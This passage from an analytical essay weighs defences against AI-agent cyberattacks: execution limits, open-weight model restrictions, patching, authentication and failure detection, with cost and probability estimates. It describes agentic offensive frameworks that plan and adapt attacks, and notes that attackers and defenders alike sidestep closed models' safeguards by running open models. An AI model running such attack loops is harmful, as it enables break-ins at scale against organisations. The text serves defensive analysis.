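
Removing tools would also weaken agents. In the university contest, agents that could install the tools they needed did better than those with fixed or restricted tools. But strong models can write some of the missing tools themselves, as the newest ones did in AISI's Zero Energy test, so removing tools probably affects weaker models most.

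A cap on running time would have to be very strict to prevent most development. In Arimbur's experiment with short programs, the first two rounds of repair produced at least three quarters of the gain. Long operations are easier to interrupt, but models are getting faster. A 24-hour cap would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs against Zero Energy, and at most half of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

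If the AI couldn't execute code at all, a person would have to run each command it suggested and return the result. Participants in the university contest typically took 23 seconds to do this. At that rate, the 4,200 actions that Talos found in two sessions would have taken a person about 27 hours of continuous work. A determined attacker might accept that for one valuable victim, but couldn't do it for hundreds. A novice would also have to notice faults that produce no error message.

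Honest programmers would have to copy and paste too. Some might lose little quality, since the agents that Lin and colleagues tested fixed nearly as many bugs without running code. People who need help getting a project to run would lose more. The limit also works only where the provider supplies the machine, and customers who use a model through an API normally run its code on their own computers.

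Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that every user would lose an hour a week without code execution. Removing it for everyone would take 9,999 hours from honest users for each hour it takes from an attacker. If the company restricts only suspicious accounts, and its detector flags 1,000 honest users and 90 attackers, honest users lose about 11 hours for each hour an attacker loses. Execution limits are therefore much easier to justify as a response to evidence from session monitoring than as a rule for everyone.

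### Open-weight models and free frameworks

Attackers can avoid all of these limits by running an open-weight model on their own machine, and free software can now supply the loop. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally built to test an organisation's defences. Victims in several sectors had reported attacks that used them. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the effects ranged from outages to compromised systems. The NCSC named six frameworks but added, as Martin reported, that "different tools come and go", so removing one would probably not help for long.

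*The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes two such tools that anyone can download for free. The user supplies a target and an objective, such as getting into a company's network. Agents then plan the attack, look for weaknesses and test possible ways in. When something fails, they share what they have learned and adjust, so the agents themselves run the loop during a live operation. In October, one group used a framework of this kind to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

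These tools can need very little instruction. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in. Johnson quotes him as saying that the attacker didn't tell the agent how to look for weaknesses, yet it had broken in after 90 minutes. This roughly fits the loop view, but the framework's designers had also built their expertise into it. Brief instructions don't prove that the attacker was a novice either, since an expert may also keep them brief.

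The protection these limits still provide depends on how far open models trail the best ones. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and a narrower one since. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, open models that trail by 6 to 10 months can complete tasks roughly a quarter to two fifths as long as the best models can. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Sabin in November that open-weight models "are getting close to frontier-level capabilities". He didn't put a number on the gap, and his company sells protection against such attacks.

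The limits may therefore delay attackers' access to the newest abilities by some months. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems. It matters less for easy targets, because finding a forgotten key doesn't require the best available model.

Open models may help novices less than they help experts. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, says these models can be cheaper than closed ones but harder to set up (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). The largest need more memory than most home computers have, so many users rent access from a hosting company. That company could monitor its customers or limit what they do, but it may have little interest in doing so. Other attackers use stolen or illegally resold access to commercial models, which at least leaves a record with the provider.

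Governments could restrict the release of open models, an idea that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others have raised. Restrictions wouldn't remove the copies people already have, and they could hurt defenders. When agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first tried using a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked its requests. Hugging Face then used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai to help fend off the attack. This is only one case, and a provider could solve the same problem by verifying defenders in advance, but a company that isn't verified when an attack begins may not have time to apply.

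In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of familiar attacks rather than create new kinds. The attacks it has seen since September fit that forecast. This helps defenders, because they already know how to fix most of the weaknesses involved.

### Measures at the target

Installing the patch for a known flaw stops attackers from exploiting it with any model, open or closed. They then have to find another way in, and each failed attempt costs money and may attract attention.

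The money alone is currently a weak deterrent. Forlini reports that one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from late September 2026 and succeeded at about 100 companies. The hacker used DeepSeek and Claude models, at a cost of about $5,000. The average cost of a breach is

cost per breach = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

The campaign made 1,200 attempts at about $4.17 each, and 8.3% succeeded, so each breach cost about $50. If better defences had reduced the success rate to 0.5%, each breach would have cost about $830. An attacker who expects a large ransom might still pay that, but the same campaign would have produced 6 victims instead of 100.

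Fast patching now matters more. The NCSC returned to the subject on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Installing patches within 12 hours instead of once a month cuts the time a flaw stays open after the fix appears from about 15 days on average to half a day at most. But hurried patches can break things. Johnson notes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have contributed to recent outages in the United States.

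Strong authentication addresses a different weakness, passwords that can be guessed or stolen, by requiring a second identity check such as a physical security key. The attacker in Amazon's case relied on logins without this check and mostly gave up on better-defended systems.

A website can also limit wrong password guesses. In one of Talos's cases, an agent tried about 1.9 million passwords. With a limit of ten wrong guesses an hour, trying them all on one account would have taken almost 22 years. The limit doesn't protect someone whose password is among the first ten guesses, so it works best alongside the second check.

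Detecting repeated failures removes an advantage the loop has on the attacker's own machine, where failures have almost no consequences. The six-step project could instead be a live attack with up to three tries per step, where half of all failed tries alert a defender who ends the attack.

| Chance that each try works | No failures detected | Half of failures end the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 3% |
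| 70% | 85% | 31% |
| 95% | Over 99% | 86% |

If each try works 70% of the time, detection reduces the attack's chance of success from 85% to 31%. If patches and better authentication also lower that 70% to 40%, the attack succeeds only 3% of the time. But detecting failures does little against a model that seldom fails (last row). Detection should therefore work best against a novice with an older open model. It should work less well against someone with the newest one, so defenders also need to reduce the number of ways in.

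Failures are easy to notice while the frameworks are noisy, but according to Martin, the NCSC warns that this may change if later ones "prioritise stealth". Defenders also have little time to respond. Sabin reports that the FBI has seen intrusions go from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and some firms that help victims are so busy that they have turned cases away. A small company with nobody on duty at night would need its systems to lock accounts or disconnect machines automatically, even though this would sometimes lock out an employee who has forgotten a password.
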